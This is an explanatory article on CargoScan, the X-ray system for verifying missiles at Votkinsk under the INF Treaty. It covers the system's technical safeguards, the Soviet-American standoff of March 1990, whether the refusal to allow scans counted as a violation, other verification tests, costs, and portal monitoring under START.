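The Soviets could also measure the beam's power during calibration and scans, as long as this did not spoil the image. A stronger beam would have made the images less grainy, but according to The Moscow Times, Soviet officials worried that it might affect the missile's solid fuel. The measurements could show whether the beam matched the agreed figures, but not what the computer did with the data.

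The Americans turned the beam on and off when a sensing device detected the markers Soviet crews had put on the railcar. At the railcar's nominal speed of 18 centimetres per second, turning the beam off half a second late would have added 9 centimetres to the image, more than the 7-centimetre margin at that end. The agreement allowed no tolerance beyond the margins.

The height of the X-ray detectors determined which parts of the missile the machine recorded between the markers. Soviet officials supplied the data for setting the height, because they knew exactly how the missile lay in its canister. The Americans then adjusted the detectors while the Soviet officials watched, and the Soviet side confirmed the setting. If the Soviet data were wrong, the image would miss part of the agreed area, and the Americans could repeat the scan.

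This adjustment to the detectors controlled what CargoScan recorded, but X-rays could still pass through the rest of the missile. Soviet officials could therefore put a shield in the beam to keep X-rays away from the excluded parts. Even if someone had set the detectors wrongly, there would have been little radiation from the middle of the missile to record.

The agreement did not specify the shield's size or position, but the shield could have been fairly small. With the missile 4.55 metres from the source, a block 31 centimetres high and 1 metre from the source would have shaded the whole 139-centimetre band. The block would have had to be thick, because it takes roughly 5 or 6 centimetres of lead to reduce a beam of this energy to a tenth of its strength.

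### Radiation detectors on the railcar

The two sides also planned to attach small radiation detectors to the railcar to check where the beam had gone. They were considering two types. In an ionization chamber, radiation knocks electrons off gas atoms, and the resulting electric charge shows the dose. A thermoluminescent sensor contains a crystal that stores some of the radiation's energy and releases it as light when heated.

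Between scans, the detectors stayed in a tamper-resistant container under joint control. The procedure for using them was as follows.

1. An inspector and a Soviet escort confirm that every detector reads zero.
2. They choose two detectors at random, expose them to a known level of radiation, and both read the results.
3. Soviet officials attach the detectors to the side of the railcar facing the X-ray source, while the inspectors watch. Some go inside the area to be imaged and some outside it, and others go where they can measure background radiation. The two sides record each detector's number and position.
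4. After the scan, Soviet officials take the detectors to the reading area.
5. Both sides read the detectors. They read thermoluminescent sensors together, but with ionization chambers the Soviet side goes first and the Americans second.

The last step probably differed because heating a detector's thermoluminescent crystal normally clears its stored signal, so the two sides would have had only one chance to see the reading.

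Both sides had reason to want the first two steps, because a detector that someone had already exposed could have made a proper scan look like a violation, and a dead one could have hidden a real overrun. Testing only two detectors would often have missed a fault. The agreement did not fix the number of detectors, but if there had been twenty and one was faulty, the chance of picking it would have been one in ten for each scan and about two in three over ten scans.

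A detector in the beam's path would have been easy to tell from one outside it, because the dose at the railcar wall during a scan was thousands of times the natural background dose in an hour. The beam was less than 2 centimetres wide there, so closely spaced detectors near the markers could have shown an overrun of a few centimetres.

The detectors were less useful for checking the excluded band. Without a shield, X-rays would have passed through the band on every scan, and detectors there would have given high readings even if CargoScan had recorded nothing from it. The agreement provided for monitoring the "zone irradiated" but required erasure only if the "imaged zone" was too large. Detectors behind a shield could have confirmed that it was blocking the beam. Without one, Soviet officials had to rely on the height of CargoScan's own X-ray detectors and on the image itself.

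### Erasing some images and keeping others

If an image went beyond the agreed zone, the inspectors had to erase it from CargoScan's memory while Soviet officials watched, and then scan the missile again. They also had to explain the incident in their monthly report. If an image stayed within the zone, the Americans stored it permanently at the portal.

These two rules were hard to combine in one machine. Permanent storage gave the Americans evidence in case of a later dispute and would have been most secure on a medium that nobody could alter, but erasure required a medium that the inspectors could wipe completely. CargoScan could have met both needs by holding each new image in temporary memory until the two sides had read the radiation detectors, then saving it. The agreement did not require this order, or explain how Soviet officials could be sure that no second copy remained on a disk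 or tape. Soviet officials raised tape storage among their concerns in February 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Erasure also came too late to stop the inspectors from seeing an image. They could look at the screen before anyone had read the radiation detectors, and they might remember an unusual detail. The markers, the detector height and the shield mattered more than erasure because they could prevent the machine from recording such a detail.

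For each permitted image, the Americans printed two paper copies. An inspector and a Soviet escort signed both, and one went into each side's copy of the monthly report. This gave Soviet officials a record of every image the Americans reported, and they could add written comments. The signatures also made it difficult for either side to substitute a different picture later. However, a paper print may show fewer shades of grey than the stored data, so an analyst with the original file might have seen more than the print showed.

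The protocol allowed a more direct check on the stored files using "data authentication devices", which typically attach a code to data so that any later change can be detected. In December 1989 the two sides agreed that either could install these devices once both had settled how the devices would work.

Inspectors also had a duty of secrecy that continued after they left the job. But they could disclose what they had learned with permission from the "inspecting Party," which for Americans at Votkinsk was the United States. The rule therefore did little to stop the American government from using the images itself, though it did restrict publication. When Ritter wrote an article about the Votkinsk plant in 1991, the Defense Department objected to his use of unclassified inspection reports.

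### What happened when a scan failed

The agreement set different rules for different kinds of failure.

| Problem | What the inspectors did | Could the railcar leave without a usable image? |
|---|---|---|
| CargoScan was faulty before the scan | Tried to repair it | Yes, if they could not repair it within four hours |
| The Soviet side, or an event outside either side's control, had caused that fault | Repaired it | No, the car had to wait |
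| The image went beyond the agreed zone | Erased it and scanned again | No such right |
| Part of the agreed area was missing | Moved the car back and scanned again | No such right |
| The image was too poor and CargoScan was faulty | Tried to repair it | Yes, if they could not repair it within four hours |
| The image was too poor but CargoScan was working | Scanned again | The agreement set no limit on repeats |

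The four-hour limit stopped the Americans from holding up missile deliveries with a machine that kept breaking down. Without the exception for faults caused by the Soviet side, plant officials could have avoided a scan by damaging the machine or cutting its power. The Americans also had some protection against ordinary breakdowns, because they could keep spare parts at the site and the equipment list included a backup generator.

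The exceptions appeared only in the rule for faults found before a scan. If a poor image revealed a fault, the railcar could leave after four hours even if the Soviet side had caused it. This may have been a drafting oversight, since the reason for the exception applied equally in both cases. The agreement also did not say who would decide what had caused a fault, so the two sides could have disagreed about whether a railcar had to wait.

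### What the two sides left until after installation

The negotiators had not yet chosen between the two types of radiation detector. They gave themselves three months after CargoScan's installation to test both, and agreed that they could use both if they still disagreed. This was sensible, because neither side could block the check by rejecting the other's choice.

If an image was too poor to show whether the canister held an SS-20, the Americans could check CargoScan, but only using "objective criteria" that the two sides would set when they installed it. These might have included how sharply the machine showed the edge of a test object. If the two sides could not agree on criteria, the inspectors would have had no settled way to show that a fault had caused a poor image.

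According to the FAS history, the X-ray source arrived last and was installed in January 1990. If the three months began then, the detector tests could have continued into April. The agreement did not make clear whether the Americans had to wait for the results before scanning missiles.

The rules included no formal step at which both governments would declare CargoScan ready. The Americans could point to the rule that let them begin "installing and using" equipment once both sides had signed the inventory. The Soviet side could reply that several checks depended on arrangements the two sides still had to make. The Federation of American Scientists history, describing the position in June 1989, also lists Soviet approval of the equipment and operating procedures as a step before scanning. The four-hour rule could not settle this disagreement because it covered only a machine that had broken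 down.

### The American conditions for a Soviet machine at Magna

Before the Soviet Union could install an imaging machine at the Hercules plant, it had to explain how the machine would store data, how inspectors would review the data, and which features would "preclude it from imaging" excluded parts of a missile. The agreement contained no equally specific request for a description of CargoScan's data storage, although the manuals may have covered it.

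The Americans also wanted details of the machine's safety controls and radiation shielding. The Soviet side had to provide the size and layout of the detectors and their distance from the source, so that the Americans could design and construct the building. The two governments had not yet chosen the type of radiation source, and they would have had to agree on how to use the machine before installation could start.

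The Magna rules required the two sides to settle more before installation than they had at Votkinsk, perhaps partly because the Americans already had a specific machine to offer, while the Soviet imager was little more than an outline. Its listed functions included producing an "overall two-dimensional" image, so the Americans had good reason to ask what would keep it from showing too much.

Delay also had different consequences at the two plants. If the Americans were slow to approve a Soviet imager at Magna, Soviet inspectors would keep their direct access to rocket stages. Missiles could leave Votkinsk without an X-ray while the two sides argued over CargoScan, and the Americans could rely only on their right to open eight canisters.

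## The dispute of February and March 1990

On 9 March 1990, three missiles left Votkinsk without an X-ray, after a nine-day standoff over the first of them. The American site commander considered CargoScan ready and objected. The two governments then settled the dispute in less than two weeks, and the machine began imaging missiles. Nearly everything known about these events comes from American officials and inspectors, who agree on the main sequence but not on whether the Soviet Union broke the treaty.

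### A machine more than a year late

The United States was supposed to have CargoScan working by the end of December 1988, according to Ritter, but engineers were still testing it in America the following summer. Meanwhile, Soviet crews had laid the foundation for its building, added a railway spur and put up a shielding wall. According to the FAS history, all the modules were in place by mid-November 1989, when Soviet officials indicated that the final installation could go ahead. The X-ray source followed in January 1990, after the two governments signed the Memorandum of Agreement. American experts tested the system and declared it ready.

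In late February, Soviet officials raised several concerns, including magnetic tape storage, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, who had returned as American site commander that month, answered them point by point. According to the Federation of American Scientists account, he said the treaty and the memorandum authorized him to use the machine and set out its operating procedures. The Soviet officials disagreed.

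### Nine days in the inspection building

On 1 March the Soviet side declared that a railcar carrying a missile was about to leave. Peterson's inspectors made their usual measurements, and he then asked for a scan. Soviet officials refused to move the car to CargoScan because they had not agreed that the machine was ready for use.

Lifflander was inside the railcar measuring the canister when the lights briefly failed. He recalls in The Moscow Times that the inspectors had expected a conflict as soon as the car came out of the gate. The White House asked the Kremlin for a time-out, and the two sides agreed to move the car into the heated inspection building in the American compound, where they watched over it together. The Soviet guards put their rifles on the floor while the inspectors threw a foam football around.

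This arrangement suited both sides for a while because the missile stayed out of the X-ray beam and the Americans could be sure that nobody had swapped or altered it. But the arrangement also held up a delivery, and the plant had more missiles to ship.

On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that the car would leave immediately and others would follow without a scan. According to the Federation of American Scientists account, Peterson declared that the Soviet side had denied the United States its right to image the missile. He ordered photographs and asked for the canister to be opened, which the treaty allowed eight times a year. The Soviet crew opened it, and the inspectors saw three stages, as expected in an SS-25.

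Two more railcars carrying missiles left later the same day. Inspectors checked them by hand, but the account does not mention any other canisters being opened. If the inspectors had only the outside measurements, they could not tell whether these two missiles were SS-25s or SS-20s. Lifflander describes only the first missile, for which the Americans had much better evidence.

Lifflander's account also differs from the official history on how that missile came to leave. In the official history, Peterson asked for the opening in response to the Soviet announcement. In Lifflander's version, the American commander first asked the Soviets to "pop the lid", and they then moved the car out of the building and again demanded that the Americans agree to its departure. He writes that Washington had by then given the team at Votkinsk full authority to decide, but he does not make clear whether the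 team agreed. If it did, even reluctantly, the missile's departure would be weaker evidence of a violation than if it had left over an American objection.

### The American case

The documents Peterson cited gave the inspectors the right to X-ray declared missiles, and neither required the two governments to declare jointly that the machine was ready. The Soviet side had also helped build the facility and cleared the final installation in November, so the Americans could fairly ask why it was raising basic objections in late February.

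The inspectors also had to consider that if they postponed scanning whenever a question was unanswered, the Soviet side could keep asking questions while missiles continued to leave. There was no deadline for Soviet approval comparable to the four-hour limit on the inspectors' own repairs.

Opening canisters was only a partial substitute for X-raying them. In *The INF Treaty*, a talk he gave before the machine went to Votkinsk, Lajoie explained that inspectors looking into an open canister had trouble seeing past the third stage. They were worried about the second stage, and still had no agreed instrument for measuring it there. He also described a more elaborate way to cheat, in which the plant would hide an SS-20 inside a sleeve made to look like an SS-25. He admitted that this was not the most likely scheme at the one Soviet site where 30 Americans lived, but an X-ray would defeat it.

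Lajoie acknowledged how this looked to the Soviets, saying that the inspectors were "poking around a Soviet ICBM" to check a treaty that covered only shorter-range missiles.

### The Soviet case

Soviet officials could accept the American right to X-ray missiles and still argue that the machine was not ready. The two sides had yet to settle several safeguards, and their trial of radiation detectors was probably not over on 1 March. Soviet officials could not fully check whether a scan had stayed within the agreed limits until this work was done.

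A mistake would also have affected the two sides differently. If scanning began a few weeks late, the Americans would know less about a few missiles, though they could still open some of the canisters. If a scan revealed too much about the SS-25, the Soviet Union could not undo the disclosure, even if the inspectors erased the image.

This argument is partly a reconstruction, because the American accounts list Soviet objections but give little of the reasoning behind them. The Soviet press of the time is little help. Two US government collections of translated articles, the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Arms Control* (1990) of 3 April and JPRS's *Arms Control* (1990) of 18 April, list nothing about Votkinsk in their tables of contents.

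The table shows who reported each concern. The reasons in the last column are inferences, except in the bottom row, where Ritter gives the reason himself.

| Soviet concern | Reported by | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic tape storage | Federation of American Scientists | The Americans could copy a tape or study it elsewhere |
| Joint operating procedures | Federation of American Scientists | Soviet officials had to take part in several of the checks |
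| X-ray safety procedures | Federation of American Scientists | The beam could endanger crews, and perhaps the missile |
| Effect on the solid fuel | The Moscow Times | The plant had to deliver a missile that worked |
| Exposure of design details | The Moscow Times | The SS-25 was a modern missile outside the treaty |
| Data collection beyond the treaty | Ritter | The Americans lacked detailed drawings that could have reassured the Soviets |

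The worry about the fuel was probably the weakest of these. A normal scan gave each point on the railcar wall about a tenth of a rad. If the car had stuck during a scan at the beam's highest permitted strength, one narrow strip of the wall would have received about 87 rads a minute. Manufacturers commonly use similar machines to X-ray finished solid-fuel motors for cracks, so even a stuck railcar was unlikely to result in damage to the missile.

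A person standing in the beam at the same distance, however, would have received about 1.4 rads a second in the exposed strip of their body, and within a few seconds the dose would have exceeded that of a typical hospital CT scan. Soviet crews worked around the railcar, so their managers had good reason to want clear rules on who could stand where and who could switch on the source.

The missing drawings made the other concerns harder to answer, because detailed blueprints might have convinced Soviet officials that the machine would collect only what the treaty required. Ritter says the Americans did not have them because they had hurried to turn portal monitoring from a theory into a working site.

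Much of the other American equipment at Votkinsk had the same problem. For *Logistics Support for U.S. Perimeter and Portal Monitoring Sites* (1990), Air Force captain Richard Trembley interviewed people who had built, supplied and run the post. Sandia National Laboratories had developed the main monitoring system as a demonstration and had not expected anyone to deploy it. When the treaty took effect, the contractor took the system apart and shipped it to Votkinsk, and the drawings came later.

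These interviews also suggest that the two sides could see the same request differently. One American complained to Trembley that any unexplained item in a document gave the Soviets "an excuse to demand more pointless detail." A Soviet security officer would probably have thought it reasonable to ask about an unexplained item in a machine that looked through missiles. An official designing equipment for the next arms treaty responded to this problem by planning to avoid software where he could and use simple electrical hardware, because the Soviets would understand it and "have more confidence in it."

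### Whether the machine saw more than the treaty allowed

A common short explanation of the dispute is that the X-ray could reveal more than the treaty allowed. The hardware certainly could, which is why the two governments had limited the image to two strips.

However, none of the accounts documents an image that went beyond those strips, before or after the dispute. It is unlikely that the Americans took one beforehand. Colonel Englund, who had become the inspection agency's chief of staff, told Trembley that the Americans X-rayed "the first railroad car on the 21st of March". If he was right, the January tests did not involve a departing missile, and the Soviets objected in February before the Americans had X-rayed one.

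The dispute was therefore about what the machine might record and whether Soviet officials could tell what it had recorded. Two of the three objections in the official history, to tape storage and to joint procedures, fit this explanation well. The claim that Soviet officials feared for the SS-25's design secrets rests on the recollections of Lifflander and Ritter, who were both inspectors at Votkinsk. The claim is plausible, but neither cites a Soviet document.

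Soviet engineers may have found a specific weakness, such as a setting that would have let the machine store more data than it printed, though no account identifies one. The Americans later changed some procedures, which suggests that at least one objection was practical enough to fix.

### Pressures at home

CargoScan was the only part of the verification system behind schedule, according to The Moscow Times, and opponents of the treaty in Washington made use of the delay. The most prominent was Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Ritter writes that Helms and his allies accused the American inspectors of incompetence and the Soviets of breaking the rules, and wanted the United States to leave the treaty.

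Each month without a working machine made the inspectors look incompetent, while a Soviet refusal to allow a scan supported the charge of cheating. This may explain why the Americans insisted on scanning the missile that left on 1 March instead of spending a few more weeks on the remaining arrangements.

The Votkinsk plant had a different problem, because its customer, the Soviet Defence Ministry, had warned that it would fine the plant for late deliveries. Soviet officials told the Americans that the plant already owed $27,000 and asked, only half joking, whether they would help to pay. Lifflander says this seriously worried the managers, because most of the town depended on the plant. A former director whom the staff revered had also killed himself the week before the standoff.

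The fines probably made the plant impatient, but they do not explain why it refused the scan, since a scan would have released the missile just as quickly. The refusal more likely came from officials responsible for secrecy. Ritter names one of them at the plant, Vyacheslav Lopatin, who was in charge of technical security and involved in every controversy between the two sides.

The treaty had critics in the Soviet Union too. In March 1990 a journal published a letter by Captain E. Gams, a military officer and member of the Soviet parliament, which appears in translation in the JPRS collection. Gams complained that the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,752 missiles and the United States only 859, and called the treaty a "major diplomatic defeat". He also thought that inspections could not prevent cheating, because a determined government could always fool the inspectors. The letter suggests that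 Soviet officials, like the Americans, could expect criticism at home if they gave way, though it does not mention Votkinsk and nothing links it to the standoff.

### Five days of talks

After the three missiles left, Secretary of State James Baker sent an official protest to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The two governments agreed to send experts to Votkinsk. George Look, who represented the US Secretary of Defense on the Special Verification Commission, led the American group. Lev Kokurin, the Soviet defence industry's representative for Votkinsk, led the Soviet group.

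They spent five days discussing CargoScan's procedures and technical problems with the people who dealt with the machine. According to the Federation of American Scientists account, these included Peterson; Colonel Connell, who now directed portal monitoring for the inspection agency; and Anatoly Tomilov of the Soviet Ministry of Defence Industries. Lifflander dates the visit to the week after the missile left, which would put the talks between about 12 and 18 March, a few days before the first scan on 21 March.

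During the first year, according to the Federation of American Scientists, questions about equipment had gone from Votkinsk to the two governments and then to the commission in Geneva. In March 1990 the governments instead sent negotiators to the machine, where they could look at a disputed setting or storage device together and ask the operators how it worked.

The two sides agreed on "technical and operational steps" to meet the Soviet concerns. According to the official history, these changes did not affect CargoScan's ability to operate within the limits of the memorandum. In return, the Soviet side agreed to let the machine start work. By the end of March, it was imaging departing railcars under the new procedures.

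Exactly what changed is much less clear. The history does not list the steps, and the later report to Congress adds only that the United States modified its procedures so that the Soviets would accept them. Ritter credits John Sartorius, a junior Army officer with exceptional knowledge of the treaty, with helping to craft the compromise, but his article does not give the terms either. He says his book, *Disarmament in the Time of Perestroika* (2022), covers the technical and political issues in detail.

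The inspectors' duty of secrecy is one reason for the lack of detail. Ritter felt free to publish a full account only after the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

The Soviet objections suggest that the settlement may have changed how the Americans stored tapes, what Soviet officials could watch, and where people stood while the beam was on. If the machine could still do everything the memorandum allowed, the Americans probably did not accept a smaller image. But no account confirms any of this, including whether the Americans stopped using magnetic tape.

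The agreement can support either side's view of the dispute. The Soviets' objections were probably more than an excuse for delay, since they won changes, but they had not needed to block scanning altogether, because the Americans kept the capability they wanted. If both descriptions of the settlement are accurate, the two sides could perhaps have reached it in February, before any missile was waiting at the gate.

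### A violation or an ambiguity

Lifflander writes in The Moscow Times that the Americans declared the incident a treaty "ambiguity", not a violation. In its March 1993 report on treaty compliance, however, the US government listed the CargoScan incident as one of six violations of the INF Treaty. The others included errors in Soviet data and missiles parked just outside the agreed boundaries of two elimination sites. The physicist David Hafemeister reproduced excerpts from the report in *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005).

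Both accounts may be correct, because they could describe different stages. Lajoie said his agency recorded what its inspectors found and left broader judgments about compliance to Washington. The officers at Votkinsk may have reported an ambiguity in March 1990, and other officials may have reached a harsher conclusion later. By 1993 the Soviet Union no longer existed, so the harsher term also carried less diplomatic risk.

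The refusal itself can reasonably be called a "violation." The treaty gave the Americans a right to image missiles, they asked to use it, and the Soviet side let three missiles leave without being imaged. "Ambiguity" better describes the reason for the refusal, because the two sides had agreed on the right before they finished agreeing on how to exercise it. Peterson's statement on 9 March and Baker's protest suggest that the American government took the more serious view from the start, whatever term it used.

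According to the excerpts in Hafemeister, the Soviets refused for ten days to allow X-rays. The standoff over the first missile lasted from 1 to 9 March, which is nine days even counting both dates. The small difference may come from how someone counted. But the Americans had to wait 20 days between the first refusal and the first scan.

Hafemeister considered none of the six violations militarily significant and attributed them mostly to Soviet sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. He had worked for the Senate committee that asked for the report and was unhappy with the result, which gave about four pages to INF violations and a fifth of a page to compliance. Readers can still check his judgment on CargoScan. If the two missiles whose canisters apparently stayed closed had both been SS-20s, they would have equalled about 0.3 percent of the 654 SS-20s that the Soviet Union destroyed.

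The American negotiator Paul Nitze had asked only that verification of the INF Treaty let the United States detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond. By that standard, the refusal was a minor matter. In 1992, during hearings on the next arms treaty, Baker said verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate danger. Under this stricter test, the refusal deserved a protest even if all three missiles were SS-25s, because a government that got away with refusing three scans might refuse more.

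### Drawn pistols and a treaty in danger

In The Washington Post, the columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak claimed that Soviet guards "drew their pistols against unarmed U.S. technicians" during the standoff. In The Moscow Times, Lifflander calls this claim hysterical. He writes that two soldiers always accompanied a missile railcar, but that they carried Kalashnikov rifles, not pistols, and never pointed them at anyone.

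The columnists' version is probably wrong. Lifflander was there, though he wrote his account 25 years later and plainly admired the treaty. The official history gives him some indirect support. It presents the events of 9 March as extremely serious and describes Peterson's response in detail, but does not mention any threat with a weapon. Guards drawing pistols on inspectors would have been worse than a missed X-ray, and Peterson would have had good reason to report it.

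Ritter also claims that the crisis threatened to bring down the treaty and that Sartorius "literally saved" it. Helms and his allies did want the United States to withdraw, and a long Soviet refusal would have helped them. But the Soviet side kept the first missile under joint watch for nine days, opened its canister when asked and received the American experts the following week. Neither government is known to have threatened to leave the treaty, though the dispute could have become that serious if the two sides had not settled it.

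## Whether the X-ray was needed: other tests, costs and later treaties

American inspectors watched the Votkinsk gate for more than twenty months before they X-rayed their first missile. Until then, their only way to tell an SS-25 from an SS-20 was to open canisters, which the treaty allowed eight times a year. At former SS-20 bases, inspectors had another test, counting the neutrons from a missile's warheads. The case for CargoScan therefore depends on what cheating it could have caught that these two simpler tests would have missed.

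### What eight openings could catch

Suppose 60 missiles leave the plant in a year, five of them are SS-20s hidden in SS-25 canisters, and inspectors open eight canisters at random. The chance that the first canister holds a real SS-25 is 55 in 60. If it does, the chance that the second does too is 54 in 59, and so on. Multiplying all eight fractions gives a 48 percent chance that the inspectors see only SS-25s, so they have a 52 percent chance of catching at least one SS-20.

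The result depends heavily on how many missiles the plant hides.

| SS-20s hidden among 60 missiles | Chance that eight random openings catch at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 20 | 97% |

To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of five hidden missiles, the inspectors would need to open 27 of the 60 canisters. If only one missile were hidden, they would need to open 57. X-raying every canister would catch even a single missile, as long as the machine worked and the inspectors read the image correctly.

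How much this matters depends on how strict verification has to be. Twenty SS-20s would have carried 60 warheads, and opening eight canisters would almost certainly have exposed a scheme of that size within a year. That would probably have satisfied Nitze, but Baker's stricter standard would have been much harder to meet this way.

Even slow cheating would have become risky over time. If the plant had hidden one SS-20 among 60 missiles every year, the chance of discovery would have reached 51 percent after five years and 84 percent after thirteen. A single discovery would also have cast doubt on every missile that had left the plant earlier.

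These figures assume that the plant could not predict when the inspectors would open a canister. But Soviet officials knew how many openings the Americans had used, and the count started again each 1 June. If the Americans had used their eighth opening in February, the plant could have shipped SS-20s until the end of May without risking another. The inspectors therefore needed to keep at least one opening in reserve, which left fewer for the rest of the year. They also did not know in advance how many missiles would leave the plant.

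The calculation also assumes that inspectors would recognise any SS-20 they uncovered. This assumption is reasonable for an ordinary SS-20, which has two stages instead of three, but less reasonable for one inside the kind of disguise Lajoie described.

### Counting neutrons at missile bases

The Soviet Union planned to convert some of its SS-20 bases to SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that a canister on an SS-25 launcher might conceal an SS-20. They argued that the missiles could be told apart by their warheads, since the SS-20 carried three and the SS-25 only one. According to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, another part of the official history, the Soviet side agreed after considerable discussion to let inspectors measure the fast neutrons coming out of a canister.

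The plutonium in a nuclear warhead gives off neutrons because some of its atoms split by themselves, and many of these neutrons pass through the canister wall. Three warheads would normally emit more neutrons than one, and in a different pattern. But the amount also depends on a warhead's design, so the two sides needed readings from real missiles before they could rely on the test. An American team took part in these benchmark measurements at two Soviet bases in the summer of 1989.

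The Federation of American Scientists text of the 1989 agreement sets out the full procedure.

1. Soviet officials present nine canisters of each type, and the inspectors choose two of each for the benchmark.
2. While the inspectors watch, Soviet officials take readings on a horizontal square, four metres on each side, just below the front of the canister. They measure 57 points that they can reach under both types of missile, and can agree on up to 24 more. They also measure nine points along the top of the canister and seven up one side.
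3. The inspectors choose one canister of each type for the Soviet side to open, to confirm that it holds the right missile.
4. At later inspections, the inspectors choose up to ten of the points on the square and up to four along the top.
5. If every reading is within 50 percent of the SS-25 benchmark for that point, the missile passes. If any reading differs by more, the Soviet side has to open the canister.
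6. After measuring all the canisters at the site, the inspectors choose one for the Soviet side to open, whatever its readings were.

They took two readings at each point, and a third if the higher was more than 30 percent above the lower. This reduced the risk that a brief fault or a miscount would determine the result.

The difference between the missiles could be much larger than the 50 percent tolerance. If the SS-25 benchmark at one measuring point was 100 counts, the inspectors would accept anything from 50 to 150. A missile that emitted three times as many neutrons would give 300. The real ratio varied from point to point, which is why the agreement required the benchmarks to show a clear difference in both strength and pattern. A false alarm also did little harm, because it led to an opened canister rather than an accusation.

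Removing the warheads from a hidden SS-20 would not have helped, because its readings would have fallen close to zero, more than 50 percent below the benchmark, and the Soviet side would have had to open the canister. Fitting the SS-20 with a single warhead like the SS-25's would have worked better, but the compulsory opening at the end gave the inspectors some chance of catching that.

The neutron test would have been useless at the factory gate because missiles left Votkinsk without their warheads. An SS-20 and an SS-25 would both have given readings close to the natural background. The agreement allowed neutron detectors only for inspections at bases and other declared sites, and did not include them in the equipment for Votkinsk.

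The test also revealed something about Soviet warheads, though the inspectors only counted neutrons. Measuring the neutrons' energies would have revealed more about the material inside. The benchmarks revealed more than the later inspections did. For the benchmarks, the Americans could bring a portable computer that could draw contour maps, and a map of the readings would have shown roughly where the warheads were and how strongly they emitted neutrons.

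Soviet officials could buy and examine one of the detectors before approving the others, so the United States had to choose a device it was willing to let them keep. *Verification Technologies* (1991), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, records that American export-control authorities also had to approve the detector. Sandia National Laboratories led the work on the detector, which took twelve months.

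### Comparing the three tests

| | X-ray imaging | Opening canisters | Counting neutrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles covered | Every declared missile leaving Votkinsk, if the machine worked | Eight a year at Votkinsk | Those in canisters at former SS-20 bases, when inspectors visited |
| What it revealed | The edges of the second stage | Whatever inspectors could see from the front | The strength and pattern of neutrons from the warheads |
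| Equipment cost | About $40 million, including research | Very little | Unpublished, but probably a small fraction of CargoScan's |
| Main weakness | Breakdowns, and disputes over what it recorded | Likely to miss one or two hidden missiles | Worked only on missiles with warheads |

The neutron test partly made up for how few canisters could be opened at the gate. An SS-20 that left Votkinsk undetected was of little use until it was armed and deployed, and if that happened at a former SS-20 base, inspectors might then measure it with neutron detectors. Up to ten inspectors could arrive within nine hours of naming the site, and they had 24 hours to measure the canisters there.

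But the Soviet Union could have avoided this test by sending the missile to a base that had never held SS-20s, or keeping it in storage. The treaty also limited short-notice inspections to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, and inspectors had to divide them among many sites.

CargoScan was therefore the only one of the three tests that could reliably catch a few hidden missiles at the factory, though the Americans could have detected large-scale cheating without it.

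The two governments could also have agreed on more canister openings instead of an X-ray. With 27 openings a year, the inspectors would have had a good chance of finding at least one of five hidden missiles, without a machine that required its own building and caused several months of argument. But Soviet crews would have had to open a canister about every two weeks, and the Americans would have seen the front of the SS-25 far more often. The Soviet side might reasonably have preferred an X-ray that recorded only the edges of one stage.

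### What the monitoring cost

The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) gives the fullest estimates, all in 1990 dollars.

| Item | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|
| Setting up the post at Votkinsk | $45–50 million |
| Running the post at Votkinsk | $10–20 million a year |
| Setting up the site at Magna for Soviet inspectors | $105–110 million |
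| Hosting Soviet inspectors at Magna | $20–30 million a year |
| All compliance and inspections over the treaty's inspection period | $775–1,550 million |

CargoScan's $40 million equaled two to four years of running costs at Votkinsk. It can't be added to the figures in the table, because the office listed research for the whole treaty separately, and that figure probably includes some of the machine's cost. The machine cost between 3 and 5 percent of the total.

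Most of the running costs at Votkinsk were for people. Teams of 30 rotated about every three weeks, roughly 15 times a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that each rotation cost $600,000 to $700,000 for staff and $45,000 to $80,000 for travel, or about $10 million to $12 million a year. Giving up CargoScan would have saved little, since inspectors would still have had to watch the gate and patrol the fence.

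Hosting Soviet inspectors cost the United States more than sending its own. The government reportedly spent about $100 million protecting communications around Magna from eavesdropping, two and a half times the cost of CargoScan. This expense came from making inspections reciprocal and did not help the Americans check Soviet missiles.

A year later, congressional auditors found the true costs hard to establish. The General Accounting Office's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Implementation* (1991) explains that agencies did not always record treaty spending separately. Their figures also left out the pay of full-time military staff and of everyone on temporary duty. The Congressional Budget Office had tried to include these costs by counting $250 a day for each member of the armed forces and $500 for each contractor. Its estimates are therefore closer to the full economic cost than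 to the amount Congress had to add to the budget.

Earlier research might have produced a cheaper or less contentious machine. Sandia began studying portal monitoring in late 1983 but did not settle on a design until late 1986, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The Defense Department then asked it to build a full-scale demonstration within three months. Officials who designed verification rules complained that researchers sometimes offered unusable or needlessly complex equipment, while the researchers complained of short deadlines and vague requirements. CargoScan fits both complaints, since it arrived late and without the drawings that might have reassured the Soviets.

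### What the monitoring found

No published account describes inspectors finding a banned missile at the Votkinsk gate. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) counts 749 American inspections by June 1994, including 290 under continuous monitoring.

This record does not show whether CargoScan was worth having. CargoScan may have caught nothing because the Soviet Union never planned to hide an SS-20. Or the risk of discovery may have deterred the Soviets, in which case openings alone might have been enough. The best evidence that the Americans could manage without an X-ray is that they did so for the first twenty months, when the Soviet Union still had many SS-20s, launchers and trained crews. A few hidden missiles would have been easier to use then than after May 1991, when none of the declared SS-20s were left.

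### Portal monitoring without an X-ray

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the two countries signed in July 1991, limited the number of long-range nuclear weapons, including the SS-25. It kept portal monitoring, but for mobile missiles inspectors mainly had to count how many left the factory. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to know what was inside a canister because that treaty banned certain types of missile.

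Under START, the inspected side had to declare the number and type of missiles in a departing vehicle at least 30 minutes before it reached the gate. Each mobile missile had a unique serial number, on its canister if it travelled in one. Monitors could read this number and measure the canister, after which the inspection ended. They had no right to open or X-ray a canister declared to hold a missile. Inspectors could later read the same number at a missile base and compare it with their records.

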